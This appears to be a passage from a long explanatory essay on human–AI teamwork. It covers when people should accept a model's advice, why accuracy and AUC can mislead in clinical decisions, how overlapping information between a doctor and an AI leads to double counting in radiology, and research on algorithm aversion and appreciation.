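The formula assumes that the person believes the model's stated confidence. If the model gives 80% confidence on cases where it is right only 60% of the time, the person accepts its answers and gets 0.2 per case on average, instead of the 0.5 from solving the cases themselves. Someone who had learned to distrust the model on those cases would do better. The formula also assumes that the person either accepts the model's answer or solves the case alone, but real people combine the advice with their own evidence.

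Another assumption is that the person is equally accurate on every case, which is hard to believe. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time overall but only 70% of the time on difficult cases. With k = 0.5 and β = 1, the doctor's overall accuracy gives a threshold of 0.65, but the threshold for difficult cases should be 0.45. In a yes-or-no task, the model's confidence in its top answer is always at least 50%, so the doctor should accept its advice on every difficult case. Training the model for the 0.65 threshold would treat its advice as irrelevant on many of those cases.

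Bansal and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and warn that accepting confident advice without further thought could be dangerous in practice. They also softened their main claim. Their answer to whether the most accurate AI is the best teammate changed from "No" in the preprint's abstract to "not necessarily" in the published abstract, which fits the evidence better.

### Why the training signal disappears

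Developers would find it difficult to fix the mismatch by training on realised utility, because most training uses gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters would change the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. When the person ignores the model, a small change in its output does not change the loss, so the gradient is zero and does not show which adjustments would help.

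Bansal and colleagues ran into this problem even with expected utility. Models with random starting parameters were unsure about most cases, so the simulated person solved nearly all of them and the loss stayed constant throughout training. The researchers avoided this by starting from the model already trained on log loss. Cases below the threshold still provided no gradient, and could move above it only as a side effect of changes made for other cases.

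Realised utility is harder still to train on, because it is flat above the threshold too. Once the person accepts an answer, the payoff depends only on whether it is right, so it changes only when the model's answer flips or its confidence crosses the threshold. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) proves more generally that, in decision problems with linear costs, the loss from a decision is piecewise constant in the prediction, with large flat regions separated by sudden jumps.

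*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) gives a simple example. Someone can buy up to one unit of a good whose net cost they have to predict. If the true cost is positive, they should buy nothing. Predictions of −0.1 and −10 both lead them to buy a full unit and lose the same amount, so the loss is no lower for the prediction that was nearly right. Smoothing the decision creates a gradient for predictions near zero but leaves the loss flat elsewhere.

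The usual solution is a *surrogate loss*, which replaces the true loss with one that has a useful gradient wherever the decision is wrong. The most familiar surrogate, log loss, provides a gradient on every case. This makes it easy to train with, but also leads the model to use some of its limited capacity on cases that the person will solve anyway. Bansal and colleagues tried a compromise that matched log loss above the threshold and was constant below it, but it improved realised utility marginally at best.

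### Language models have the same gap

Many benchmarks for language models mark each answer simply right or wrong. Under this scoring, a model can gain a point by guessing but not by saying "I don't know", even if the user would much rather know that the model was unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold and a penalty in the question. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores zero. If c is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is c − 9(1 − c), which is positive only if c is above 0.9. This is the same rule as for accepting advice, with β = 9 and an alternative worth zero.

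Training can have the same problem as testing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards doesn't penalise guessing and often makes a model's confidence less reliable. They add a proper scoring rule that penalises the model based on the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome.

Users of language models also choose which questions to ask, so a fixed test set can be misleading even if it is marked sensibly. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may assume that it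 can do all mathematics, and ask it about single-variable calculus too. If the user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers are wrong. A user who correctly limits the first model to arithmetic gets no wrong answers, but has to do all the calculus themselves.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments of how people generalise from an answer to one question to another question, and used them to predict which questions people would give to different models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people were predicted to give them. This result is a prediction based on survey answers and concerns 2024 models, so it shows that the problem is plausible but not how common it is now.

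### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

So far, all mistakes have counted equally, as they do in a benchmark's accuracy score, but in medicine some mistakes are usually worse than others. Suppose that missing a clot carries a penalty of 9 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. Suppose also that a radiologist reading the scan unaided never errs, but that the effort is equivalent to a penalty of 0.5. The earlier formula, applied to each kind of mistake, then gives a threshold of 75% confidence for accepting a "clot" answer and 95% for accepting a "no clot" answer. A model could therefore improve the accuracy of its "no clot" answers from 85% to 94% without saving the radiologist any work.

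Doctors who act on a predicted risk face the same trade-off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the risk is at least 10%, accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%. Van Calster and colleagues show that accuracy is an improper measure at most such thresholds, meaning that a model with incorrect probabilities can score higher than one with the correct probabilities.

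Log loss does take different costs into account, but it averages over all of them. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, set out the relationship:

Log loss = ∫₀¹ R(t) / (t(1 − t)) dt

R(t) is the average cost of mistakes for someone who acts when the predicted risk is at least t, with a false alarm costing t and a miss costing 1 − t. Log loss is the integral of R(t) over all thresholds, weighted by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about five times as large at a threshold of 5% as at 50%. For a hospital that always acts at 10%, only R(0.1) matters. A model can be worse than another at that threshold and still have the lower log loss because it does better at all the others.

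Researchers rarely use log loss to compare finished models. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that the most common measure was accuracy at the two general conferences and *AUC* at the health conference. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though doctors following the model would then advise against advanced surgery for women who almost certainly had cancer.

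A model with a better AUC can also be worse when its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compare a calibrated risk model that has an AUC of 0.75 with a simple yes-or-no test that has an AUC of 0.725. One in five patients has the disease, which could be cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Missing it is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, so doctors should treat anyone whose risk is at least 5%. The paper compares the two by *net benefit*:

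Net benefit = true positives / patients − (false positives / patients) × t / (1 − t)

Among 1,000 patients, the test finds 190 of the 200 with the disease and wrongly flags 400 of the other 800. Its net benefit is 0.190 − 0.400/19 = 0.169. The model's is lower, at 0.160. Its score distribution implies that it flags about 900 patients at the 5% threshold, including roughly 197 of the 200 with the disease and about 700 without it. Its seven extra detections would justify 133 extra false alarms, but it produces about 300 more than the test does. The model's AUC is higher because it does better at thresholds well above 5%, which no doctor should use for this disease.

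## What does the model add to what the person already knows?

Even a model that does well at the threshold doctors use may not help them much, because they may already have most of its evidence. An AI that reads chest X-rays could be very useful to a nurse who can't read them and nearly useless to a radiologist who has just studied the same image, even though its accuracy is the same.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, distinguish two ways to value a model. Its *standalone value*, v(A), is how much it would reduce the expected loss of someone who knew nothing else about the case and used it perfectly. Its *marginal value*, v(A | H), is how much it would reduce the loss of someone who already had the information H and used both perfectly:

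v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

A benchmark measures a model's standalone value, but a person who makes the final decision can gain at most its marginal value, which is what the model adds to what the person already knows. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be any number from zero upwards, so a benchmark score can greatly overstate or understate what the model adds.

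Their example of a high ratio is a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among a million patients, 1,000 have the disease. The AI flags 700 of them along with 9,990 healthy patients, so a patient it flags has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. The same goes for the doctor's flags. If the two are independent, they both flag 490 of the sick patients but only about 100 of the healthy ones, so a patient with two flags has an 83.1% chance.

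Suppose treatment makes sense only when the disease is more likely than not. A flag from the doctor or the AI alone never justifies treatment, so each has a standalone value of zero. Together they would pick out 590 patients, 490 of whom would have the disease.

This result depends heavily on the doctor and the AI making independent errors. If they flag exactly the same patients, the AI adds nothing and the probability that a flagged patient is ill stays at 6.5%. Even if they share only half of their false alarms, perhaps because the same harmless shadow misleads both, about 5,000 healthy patients get two flags. A patient with two flags then has an 8.9% probability of being ill, but a doctor who assumes independence will still believe it is 83.1%.

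### Possible gains and actual gains

Marginal value is an upper limit, because people rarely use advice perfectly. Amin and colleagues therefore split the effect of an AI into two parts:

Actual gain = marginal value of the AI's information − cost of using it imperfectly

The actual gain is the person's loss without the AI minus their loss with it. When loss is squared error, the loss added by imperfect use is the average squared distance between the person's final estimate and the best estimate anyone could make from the same information. If this added loss exceeds the marginal value, the person does worse with the AI than without it. A perfect reasoner never does worse, because they can always ignore a useless signal.

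Improving a model can change both its marginal value and the loss from imperfect use. If the model only gets better at things the person already knew, its standalone value rises but its marginal value barely changes. If the person then relies on it more, the loss from imperfect use may also rise.

### Measuring overlap

Amin and colleagues calculate these quantities with a simple model in which a person estimates an unknown number Y, such as the size of a tumour. There are many small, independent clues about Y. The person has seen some and the AI has seen others, and each makes an estimate by averaging their own clues. An estimate's *precision* is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so twice as many clues doubles the precision. The person's precision is τH, the AI's is τA, and τ0 is the precision of what was known before anyone looked at the case.

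The information overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has:

λ = shared clues / AI's clues = Cov(H, A | Y) / Var(H | Y)

H and A now stand for the person's and the AI's estimates. Overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person also has, so it can't exceed τH/τA. If the AI has five times as much evidence as the person, the person can have at most 20% of the AI's evidence.

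*Correlation neglect* means treating H and A as independent given Y when λ is above zero. A person who does this weights each source by its precision:

Final estimate = (τ0μ0 + τH H + τA A) / T, where T = τ0 + τH + τA

Here μ0 is the expected value of Y before anyone looks at the case. If there were no overlap, this would be the best possible estimate, with an expected squared error of 1/T. With overlap, the errors in H and A tend to point the same way, which adds twice their covariance, multiplied by the two weights: 2 × (τH/T) × (τA/T) × (λ/τH). The total is:

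Team loss = 1/T + 2λτA/T²

A perfect reasoner instead separates out the part of the AI's estimate that is new to them. That part has precision (1 − λ)² / (1/τA − λ²/τH). The perfect reasoner's loss is 1 divided by the sum of τ0, τH and this precision.

### A weaker model that helps more

In an invented example, τ0 and τH are both 1, so the person's loss without AI is 1/2, or 0.500. They can use one of two models:

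| | Redundant model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (τA) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Overlap (λ) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Loss of the model alone | 0.526 | 0.667 |
| Loss of a perfect reasoner with the model | 0.492 | 0.415 |
| Loss of a person who neglects the overlap | 0.537 | 0.416 |

The person does much better with the independent model, even though the redundant model performs much better on its own. Using the redundant model perfectly would reduce the person's loss by only 0.0082, but neglecting its overlap with what they already know adds 0.0456, so their loss rises from 0.500 to 0.537. Using the independent model perfectly would reduce their loss by 0.0846, and neglect adds back only 0.0006.

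The redundant model does harm by leading the person to give their own evidence too much weight. That evidence gets 62% of the weight when it should get 49%. The person thinks they are giving it 34%, with 31% for the model and the rest for prior knowledge, but the model's estimate mostly repeats their own.

A perfect reasoner would also choose the independent model. The gap between the two teams is 0.121 for a person who neglects the overlap and 0.076 for a perfect reasoner, so most of it comes from the information in the models and the other 0.045 comes from neglecting the overlap. Training people to reason better would shrink the gap without changing which model is better for them.

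### When does a model help?

Amin and colleagues work out who does best as the AI improves while the overlap stays fixed: the person alone, the AI alone, or a person who uses the AI but neglects the overlap. The person does better with the AI than without it if the AI's precision exceeds:

τ_aug = (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1)

This threshold is negative when λ is below 0.5, so even a very weak AI helps if most of its evidence is new to the person. Above 0.5, a weak AI does more harm through repetition than good through new information. The AI alone beats the team once its precision exceeds a further threshold:

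τ_auto = [τH − 2λτ0 + √((τH − 2λτ0)² + 8λτH(τ0 + τH))] / 4λ

With τ0 = τH = 1, the formulas give these ranges for the AI's precision:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | never | below 5.74 | above 5.74 |
| 30% | never | below 2.19 | above 2.19 |
| 60% | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | above 1.21 |
| 90% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

At low overlap, the team is best until the AI becomes strong enough to do better alone. At intermediate overlap, the AI must reach a certain strength before it helps. Above a cutoff of 75% overlap in this example, the team is never best, and whichever of the two is more accurate alone should decide. At 90% overlap, even an AI that is better than the person can make the person's decisions worse. An AI with a precision of 1.1 has a loss of 0.476 alone, but using it raises the person's loss from 0.500 to 0.529.

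At any overlap above zero, a strong enough AI does better alone than the team does, even before it has all of the person's evidence. At 10% overlap, the AI has about 57% of the person's clues when it reaches the threshold of 5.74. The person could still contribute the other 43%, but they also count the shared clues twice, and beyond this point the double counting hurts the team more than the new information helps. A perfect reasoner would correct for the overlap and never do worse than the AI alone, so the result assumes that people never learn to make this correction. Amin and colleagues argue that training or better interfaces could delay the point at which the AI does better alone.

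The formulas also imply that, if the overlap stays fixed and τ0 = τH = 1, raising the AI's precision can harm the team only while the AI is less than two-thirds as precise as the person. Above that level, every increase in precision helps the team, even if the AI alone improves faster than the team does. Among strong models, a better model can make the team worse in this framework only if it overlaps more with the person, as the redundant model does.

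Distrust also changes these results. In the framework's version for yes-or-no decisions, Kong and colleagues let the person multiply the AI's evidence by a trust factor β. Someone who ignores overlap entirely can be harmed only if λ exceeds 1 − β/2, which is 50% when they give the AI full weight and 75% when they give it half. Distrust therefore protects people from a weak, redundant AI, but it also makes them underuse a strong one. When half of the AI's evidence is shared, the AI alone starts to outperform the team at 1.62 times the person's capability if the person gives it full weight, and at 1.41 times if they give it half.

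### Does overlap stay the same as models improve?

The thresholds describe a model's development only if overlap stays fairly constant. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that better models draw more clues at random from the same pool. If people know 30% of the clues in that pool, they will know about 30% of any model's clues, however many it has. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that overlap can change if models gain access to new kinds of data, such as readings from new sensors, or if people start paying attention to different things.

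Developers choose the training data for real models, so these models probably don't learn by random sampling. A model that improves by copying expert judgments will overlap more with what experts already know than one that improves by learning from patients' later outcomes.

How often the person and the model agree is a poor measure of how much their knowledge overlaps, because accurate sources agree often even if they share nothing. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of yes-or-no cases. Researchers therefore check whether the person and the model err on the same cases more often than chance would predict. This measure can also mislead, since two observers who rely on different features may both misjudge a blurred image.

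Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap, λ, using ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer. Overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, so the stronger model had more to add. Overlap also varied by subject, from about 20% in maths to 4% in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning.

However, a second method inferred overlap from how people used the advice and gave 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama. Kong and colleagues prefer the first method because it compares the evidence directly, but that method uses the average person's success on each question, not what each individual knew. Overlap doesn't seem to be constant, but we can't tell from these data whether it rises or falls as models improve.

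ChatBench also doesn't support the idea that a better model harms people through double counting. Accuracy rose from an average of 61% across both groups without AI to 85% with GPT-4o or 80% with Llama. People responded to right and wrong advice from the two models in much the same way, so the stronger model produced the better team. The theory predicts this. People gave the AI only about 29% of the weight that a perfect reasoner would, and at that level of trust, even ignoring the overlap entirely would cause harm only if the overlap were above 86%. Both sets of overlap estimates are far below that. Kong and colleagues also reject the idea that people ignored the overlap entirely, though they can't tell how much people corrected for it.

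Other research suggests that people and models share many errors, but far from all. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and an AI 65.3%. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two AI models. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the AI would have been right about 78% of the time, but the AI's actual assistance changed people's accuracy by only a few points in either direction. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) similarly found that the mistakes people made when classifying distorted images resembled other people's mistakes more than those of almost any model.

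*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models make more similar errors as they become more capable. We would expect this if better models use more of the same evidence, but the finding doesn't show how much of that evidence people already know.

Making an existing model less redundant is not easy either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tried prompting language models to predict and correct human forecasting errors, to argue against the human view, or to rely on different information. With one exception, the models' errors remained positively correlated with people's.

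### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

The best evidence on how experts handle overlap comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the experiment varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. For each possible abnormality, they estimated its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

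The AI was CheXpert, an algorithm trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each abnormality and had no access to the clinical history. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 examples of its output and were told that it used only the X-ray.

Most of the 227 radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before seeing a patient again, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could use these two smaller groups to compare a radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without AI.

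Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main results held under several other definitions of the right answer, including one that dropped the cases where the radiologists' verdict was unclear.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions and a radiologist's would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists had information to add to the AI's predictions. Seeing those predictions moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which neither they nor the AI already had, reduced their average error by 4%.

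The average combines cases where the AI's prediction helped radiologists with cases where it hurt them. They did better with the prediction when it was confidently negative, putting the probability of an abnormality below 20%, and worse when it was uncertain. They also did better with it when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' answers:

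Log odds with AI = b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × (log odds without AI)

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the AI's prediction should shift someone's belief. A perfect reasoner would have b = d = 1 and calculate the ratio given what they already knew. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and its ratio did not account for what the radiologists already knew. So the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which is common, and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading.

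People who ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own can move in the wrong direction. Underweighting the AI can't explain the harm, because a person who only underweights it moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the advice changes their decision, it changes for the better.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI examines the same shadow and puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the 10% base rate, a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent will count it as further evidence of disease and raise their estimate to 85%. But if the AI's prediction is only a more sceptical reading of the same shadow, the radiologist should probably lower their estimate. With the weights from the experiment, they would raise it only to 67%, so underweighting makes the error smaller in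 this case.

The researchers estimated that ignoring the overlap would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, the AI's predictions widened the average gap between the radiologists' probability and the specialists' verdict by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap narrowed by 0.095 in the 25.1% of assessments where the theory predicted a clear benefit, and widened by 0.032 in the rest, where the theory allowed either result. These effects roughly cancel out, which explains how a good AI could influence so many answers without narrowing the gap on average.

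Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability. This doesn't fit the alternative explanation that they were afraid of missing something, which would have led them to raise their estimates when the AI's probability was high but not lower them when it was low.

The evidence for correlation neglect is indirect. It comes from comparing how well several formulas fit the data, which the researchers had not planned in a preregistration. The experiment also used only one AI, so it can't show that radiologists would have done better with a weaker, less redundant one. In the discussion published by Wharton Human AI Research, Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, argues that they would have, but this is a prediction from the theory.

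Correlation neglect may also matter less in other tasks. In an interview with Krass (2025) for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring contrasted the radiologists with fact-checkers in another of his experiments. The fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that was 95% sure, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge.

### Why a fixed rule doesn't solve the problem

If people combine probabilities badly, a hospital might use a formula instead, such as averaging the doctor's and the AI's probabilities or following whichever of the two is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such formula is safe in every situation, even if the doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated.

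An invented set of 20 cases shows how such a rule can fail:

| Number of cases | Doctor | AI | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% sure of disease | 80% sure of disease | disease in all 8 |
| 2 | 80% sure of disease | 60% sure of no disease | no disease |
| 2 | 60% sure of no disease | 80% sure of disease | no disease |
| 8 | 60% sure of no disease | 60% sure of no disease | disease in 4 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated, and each is right in 14 of 20 cases (70%). They disagree in four cases, and each time the less confident one is right. Following the more confident one gives the right answer in only 12 cases (60%), which is worse than either alone. Averaging their probabilities also gives 60%.

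The theorem covers fixed rules that make yes-or-no decisions using only the stated probabilities and are scored by accuracy. If such a rule never does worse than the less accurate of the two sources in any possible situation, it must essentially always follow the same source. The only real exception is when the other source is completely certain, since a calibrated source that gives a probability of 0% or 100% is always right. Even 99% isn't enough, because a source can be calibrated overall and still be wrong most of the time when the other disagrees with it.

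This result is about guarantees and doesn't imply that averaging usually fails. A fixed rule can work well if the two sources are independent, or if someone has data on how their predictions jointly relate to the truth. Campagner and colleagues add that people can go beyond a fixed rule by examining the details of a case and finding a reason to believe one source over the other. In the example, a hospital with good records of past disagreements could learn to follow the less confident source, and would then be right 80% of the time.

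## Why do people ignore a model that is better than they are?

Double counting was not the only mistake the radiologists made in the chest X-ray experiment. They also gave the AI's evidence too little weight.

The best-known form of underuse is *algorithm aversion*, which means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs at least as well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their main finding is that people do this more after seeing the algorithm make mistakes, even when they have also seen a person make bigger ones.

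### Seeing the algorithm err

In three of the paper's five experiments, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about real former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile of each one's performance among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. In the other two experiments, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers.

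The first experiment randomly divided 361 people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and the last skipped the practice. Everyone then chose to be paid for either their own forecasts or the model's on all of the next ten students. They earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

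People would have earned an average of $1.78 by using the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 by using their own. Across the experiments, people's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers.

In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Seeing human errors didn't significantly reduce the share who chose the human. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even this group chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so pride in their own work can't fully explain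 it.

People may ignore a better model partly because they expect too much. In the larger airline experiment, people without practice thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about 6. They also expected to get 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. Seeing the forecasts roughly halved both expectations, but only confidence in the model fell significantly.

However, a desire for perfect forecasts doesn't fully explain why people ignore the model. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right, those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't (55% compared with 63%).

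### A little control

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers tested whether people would use a flawed model if they could change its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted the maths test percentiles of 20 high school students. They read beforehand that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between the model's forecasts, unchanged, and their own. Others could make limited changes if they chose the model. The researchers repeated this online with both the maths and the airline tasks. The table gives the share of people who chose the model:

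| Task | Model fixed | Model adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| Maths scores, in the lab | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles), 73% (any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks), 77% (any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
| Maths scores, online | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |

Being able to move a forecast by just 2 percentiles attracted almost as many people as being able to move it by 10.

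In both maths experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average, because more of them used it. The benefit was weaker in the airline task, where people who could change ten forecasts by any amount did no better than those offered the fixed model.

The adjustments didn't make the forecasts better. In another experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to a method for their first ten forecasts. Those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged did best, and those who could change them freely did significantly worse. For the next ten forecasts, people chose their own method. The average error was 18.2 percentiles for those who used the model's forecasts unchanged, 17.9 for those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 20.3 for those who could change them freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves.

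Combining these errors with the share of people who used each model in the lab experiment gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If 32% of people use the fixed model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 = 22.5 percentiles. If 76% use the adjustable model, it is 0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5 = 19.5. A fixed model used by only 32% of people would need an average error of about 9 percentiles to match that, half the error of the real one. A model that good would probably attract more users, but the calculation shows how an organisation could gain more from a small change in the rules than from a large improvement in the model.

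### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite result. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. The researchers measured how far people moved:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of zero means that the person ignored the advice, and 100% means that they adopted it. In one experiment, 202 people guessed how many pounds a man weighed from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. People gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. They also gave more weight to algorithms when predicting the chart positions of songs (37% versus 21%) and whether one person would find another attractive (38%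 versus 26%). The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the attraction result, and on average the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

Several differences in design help explain why the two sets of findings differ. Logg and colleagues point out that their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and that people in the 2015 experiments who hadn't seen mistakes didn't avoid the algorithm either. But people can reject a model without seeing its mistakes. In the follow-up experiments, fewer than half of people chose the fixed model when they had only been told its average error.

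Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Using the airline task from 2015, Logg and colleagues found that 88% of one group chose an algorithm's estimate over someone else's, but only 66% of another group chose it over their own.

People can also prefer an algorithm to another person and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, some people received the estimate of one randomly chosen person, while others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. The best weight is about 50% for one other person's estimate and close to 100% for the combined judgment of 314. Participants gave the single person's estimate a weight of 24% and the algorithm's 34%, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

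Professionals may be harder to persuade. When Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public, the professionals gave less weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

More recent reviews also find both aversion and appreciation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, concludes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personalised treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, by about half a standard deviation (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). Appreciation was stronger when each participant saw only one kind of adviser, as in most of the experiments by Logg and colleagues. It was also stronger when studies measured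 attitudes instead of behaviour, so surveys may overstate how much people will use a model at work.

For generative AI, AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that distinguishes people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who only judge it. It reports that people making the decision strongly prefer human advice. People can also continue to underuse a language model that is much better than they are, as in the kidney diagnosis trial with GPT-5.

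People may be less likely to ignore a better model if they are told its track record. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-examined data from a well-known paper on patients' resistance to medical AI. Patients preferred a human when the human and the AI had performed equally well, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better.

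### Distrust, overconfidence and good reasons

A doctor who rejects a model's advice may underestimate the model, overestimate their own ability, or have relevant information that the model lacks. Evidence of the model's accuracy can correct distrust, but it may do little for a doctor who thinks they are even more accurate. If the doctor does have information that the model lacks, encouraging them to follow the model could make their decisions worse.

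In the original aversion experiments, the main problem was distrust of the model. People were less likely to choose the model after seeing it perform, and their lower confidence in it statistically explained part of this effect, while their confidence in the human did not. But one of the experiments found signs of overconfidence. When the researchers paid people for forecasts within 20 percentiles instead of 5, the task seemed easier. People became more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, though their confidence in the model hardly changed.

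The 88% and 66% in the experiment by Logg and colleagues show a similar pattern. Both groups were almost equally confident in the algorithm, but people trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's. Overconfidence was also the main reason the fact-checkers in Moehring's experiment underused AI advice.

Overconfidence can waste improvements in a model. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time but believes they are right 95% of the time. If checking takes no effort, they should accept calibrated advice whenever the model is at least 80% confident, but they will wait until it is 95% confident. A new version that raises the model's confidence and accuracy on a group of cases from 81% to 94% won't change their decisions. Once the model reaches 95%, they start accepting its advice, and their accuracy on those cases jumps from 80% to 95%.

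Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who judge their own ability better gain more from AI. Participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. The researchers measured ability by average accuracy, and calibration by the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. Less able people gained more from the AI, presumably because they had more room to improve. Among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated gained more.

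In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), a co-author of the earlier paper, looked for the same pattern in the data on the 227 radiologists. Martin counted any probability above 50% as a positive diagnosis. On this measure, average agreement with the specialist panel rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. Among equally calibrated radiologists, the gain was 0.69 percentage points smaller for each standard deviation increase in unaided accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, it was 0.49 points larger for each standard deviation increase in calibration.

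These are correlations, and they don't isolate overconfidence, because the measure counts underconfidence as equally bad. When Martin replaced it with confidence minus accuracy, which does separate the two, the association was no longer statistically significant. It was also not significant with another common measure of calibration. The results are modest evidence that radiologists who know how good they are use AI better, but they aren't evidence that overconfidence is why others use it less well.

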